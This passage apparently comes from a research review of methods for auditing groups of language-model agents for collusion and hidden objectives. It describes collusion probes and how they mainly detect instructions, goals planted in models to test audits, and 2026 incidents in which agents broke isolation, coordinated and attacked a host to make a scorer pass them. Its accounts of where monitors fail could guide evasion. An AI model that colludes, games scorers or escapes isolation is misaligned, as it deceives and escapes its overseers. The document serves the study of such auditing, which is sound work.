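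Even the higher ratings may be weak evidence. In one private message from this condition, an agent tells its partner which task suits it and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which is ordinary cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. Giving the pair an extra public channel instead would help separate the two.

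Copies of Kimi-K2 that were instructed to collude made plans in private but didn't carry them out. They gained no significant advantage, even when they could choose before everyone else, and they passed up options that were better for the pair. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to poor coordination, although agents with little interest in the plan could behave the same way. An auditor who read only the messages would overestimate the harm, while one who looked only at the scores would miss the attempt.

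An interaction model could show whether the private channel changed how strongly the two agents responded to each other, and whether the other agents began to respond to them. Such changes wouldn't be enough to establish collusion, but they could help identify who is in a coalition. Calculating a coalition's advantage requires knowing its members, and Nakamura and colleagues leave open how to identify them.

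### What collusion detectors detect

Another approach uses probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Some have seemed almost perfect at detecting collusion, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that these probes mostly detect whether an agent was instructed to collude.

In earlier tests, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused to follow it. In their main task, committees of three to eight agents discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. Some members secretly try to bring about the worse outcome.

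Mohsin and Rahman measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen non-colluder. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained with a published method scored 0.46 at distinguishing colluders from refusers. Their version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of agents coordinating honestly.

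They then trained a probe with refusers among its negative examples. This seemed to solve the problem until they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing. They also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to join:

| AUROC | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
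| Colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join against agents that declined | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The fall in AUROC from 1.00 to 0.61 suggests that the first probe relied mostly on the prompt's text, including a sentence telling the refusers that they had decided not to take part. Removing the text also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain some of the drop. In three replications with another task or other language models, the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80. The second probe's results show that the model contains information about the decision, but this probe isn't ready to use as an alarm. When Mohsin and Rahman improved its training data and allowed false alarms in 1% of the other discussions, it caught 45% of attempts.

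The timing of a test also matters. A rule that checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99, but it works only after the vote, when it may be too late for an auditor to prevent harm.

These controls would be just as important for an interaction model. If it grouped the colluders together, it might only have detected that they shared an instruction or a private channel, so it should also be tested on agents that refuse to collude and on honest agents that talk in private. A model fitted only to public opinions would also struggle because in 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, though most of these attempts failed. Mohsin and Rahman gave a classifier every member's public position in every round, and it caught only 5% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. An interaction model fitted to the same positions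 would probably have a similar limit.

### Planting a goal and looking for it

Researchers usually measure how often audits give the right answer by planting a goal in a model, so that they know what the audit should find. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without this access failed.

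People can audit a model with a planted behaviour only once, because afterwards they know what the behaviour is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced them with an AI investigator that starts afresh each time. They used four training procedures to plant 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, in 56 versions of a language model. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

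Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the training procedure that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for the hardest.

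Finding relevant evidence often wasn't enough. One planted behaviour was to write code only to satisfy specific tests and present it as a complete solution. A tool for inspecting the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, a good clue, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. Similarly, an auditor might learn from an accurate map of influence that three agents had begun to follow a fourth, but still have no idea what to test next.

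Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a goal tends to leave a small, recognisable trace inside the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on models with planted biases about race, gender and age. The agent was much more successful with models that tended to mention their bias (a correlation of 0.79), and it found race biases most easily and age biases least easily. A high score on planted goals is therefore weak evidence that an audit would find goals of a different kind.

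These audits examine one model at a time, whereas Mohsin and Rahman planted a goal in several members of a group. They trained copies of a model on colluders' replies but left out the original instruction, so no prompt mentioned collusion. These agents voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, compared with 0% for agents trained on honest replies. The probe trained on instructed colluders separated the two kinds of agents with an AUROC of 0.995. At its usual threshold, it flagged every group with the planted goal, but also 21% of the groups trained on honest replies. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms, but it flagged only 14% of the groups with the goal. Mohsin and Rahman caution that the probes might be responding to some other trace of the colluders' replies, since the two sets of replies could differ in style as well as purpose.

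### Two incidents with real agents

In 2026, investigators also had to work out what large groups of agents were doing when nobody had planted a goal. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on security tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two members of the nonprofit, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

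They concluded that agents with impossible tasks shared an objective that OpenAI had not intended: making the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. An analyst who saw only the attack would find it hard to tell which motive was behind it, but the agents' messages and written reasoning showed what they were looking for. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Without knowing this, an analyst would struggle to explain why the agents kept working on the problem after finding the answers.

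METR traced explicit assignments between agents and found that one agent sent roughly 10% of them during its active periods. The agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts to others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. A fitted interaction model could also have shown who was directing the work, but it would be more useful in groups where influence is less obvious.

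In the second incident, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki to pass each other answers to research tasks. Murtuza (2026) analysed the public logs in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, which shows how easily such an analysis can go wrong. The first version of the analysis found pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours, counted how many were by different agents, and compared that count with the counts after randomly shuffling the agents' names. The result seemed to be strong evidence of coordination (p = 0.0005). But the program had already discarded all pairs by the same agent, so the original count was the maximum possible, and shuffling could only lower it or leave it unchanged.

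The corrected test gave the opposite result. Different agents made 88.6% of the 27,162 pairs of edits, significantly less than if the names had been random. The main pattern was that single agents edited the same page several times in a row. Yet agents did pass messages to one another. Murtuza found vocabulary typical of these exchanges, such as "relay" and "cohort", in 4,320 edits (31.6% of the total), whereas an earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33. A check of 132 of the 4,320 edits confirmed only that they contained the expected terms, not that each one was a message to another agent.

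The choice of pages also mattered. Adding eight busy pages, including the wiki's front page, increased the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, so a model of influence fitted to all the pairs would mostly describe activity on those eight pages. Many agents visited the front page because it was the front page, so edits there could look connected even if the agents had not influenced each other.

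### From behaviour to objectives

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to infer a language model's objective from its responses, whereas the audits described so far compare behaviour with an intended goal or search for signs of a hidden one. They trained a model to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward by comparing the trained model's responses with those of the original. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of a response, and that the trained model's response usually earns more than the original's. Their method returns a probability distribution over the weights, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

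Training the original model again with the average inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward did. This is good evidence that the inferred reward works for the same purpose, but a different reward could have a similar effect on these prompts. The distribution of inferred rewards describes uncertainty only within the chosen set of features, so it would normally narrow with more data even if the true objective depended on something else. The method covers one model giving one response at a time, and it requires access to a version of the model from before the training.

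Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study groups. They assume that an agent's total reward is

its own reward + λ × the average reward of the others

where λ, unlike in Nakamura and colleagues' formula, measures altruism. It is 0 for a selfish agent and negative for one that wants to harm others. If an agent helps its partner, it might care about the partner, or helping might also benefit the agent itself. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups can determine the agents' own rewards up to a constant, if their altruism is known. In simulated games, their method also recovered the altruism levels accurately.

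They suggest this could help diagnose misaligned AI agents. However, they assume that an agent is equally altruistic toward everyone, which excludes the usual case of collusion, where agents favour members of their own group. An auditor would need a separate λ for each pair of agents, and more observations to estimate them all. Their main method first estimates each agent's policy from its actions and then infers the rewards from that policy. This comes close to inferring a rule from trajectories and then an objective from the rule, but the tests used simulated games. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) similarly infers hidden objectives from interactions, but it is meant to help autonomous systems plan around other agents.

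No published study seems to have fitted an interaction model to language-model agents and then inferred their objectives from that model. The case for using interaction models in audits therefore rests on what they could add to existing methods.

### What an interaction model could add

An auditor could track changes in influence by fitting a separate model to each day's log and looking for an agent that others suddenly begin to follow. This requires a lot of data. The 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident had about 1.4 million possible directed links, or roughly 20 for every message or file they sent, so an auditor would have to assume that most links were absent or that many agents followed the same rule. A change in influence might also have an innocent cause, such as a new stage of the project.

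Interaction models could also suggest which agents might belong to a coalition. The auditor could compare the fitted links with those expected from the agents' assigned roles, and investigate groups that are more closely linked than expected. Koopman certificates include a map of lasting factions, although the tests so far used only simulated agents. False alarms would be common in large teams. In a team of 50, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 12 of the 1,225 pairs even if no agents were colluding. After finding a suspicious group, the auditor should calculate its regret and coalition advantage on new runs, because using the same runs to choose and test the group would risk a mistake like the one in Murtuza's first analysis.

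Fitted models of interaction may be most useful for helping auditors decide where to intervene. In the hospital experiments, the agent that controlled supplies mattered far more than most others, which was obvious from its role. A fitted model might identify an equally important agent whose importance isn't obvious from its role. The auditor could then block or replace that agent's messages, run the team again and see whether the others' choices and the team's regret changed. If several objectives were still plausible, the best intervention would be one to which the team would respond differently depending on its objective, as in active reward learning. These tests require the ability to rerun the system. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for independent investigators to have that kind of access, including the ability to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

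An interaction model that finds nothing unusual would provide little reassurance, because a model can fit a log well on average and still miss rare behaviour. To find out how much it does detect, researchers could plant a goal in some members of a team and include the kinds of controls that Mohsin and Rahman used:

| Members of the team | What a good detector should do |
|---|---|
| Some have a hidden goal and act on it together | Identify them |
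| Some receive the same goal and refuse it | Raise no alarm |
| Some coordinate honestly in private | Find the links but raise no alarm |
| Some have the same documents but never communicate | Find no influence between them |
| One has a hidden goal and acts alone | Identify that agent but no coalition |

Auditors should also compare the interaction model with simpler methods, such as counting messages, grouping agents by their stated opinions, or asking a language model to read the log. If the interaction model finds no more of the planted coalitions than these methods do at the same false-alarm rate, auditors have little reason to fit it.
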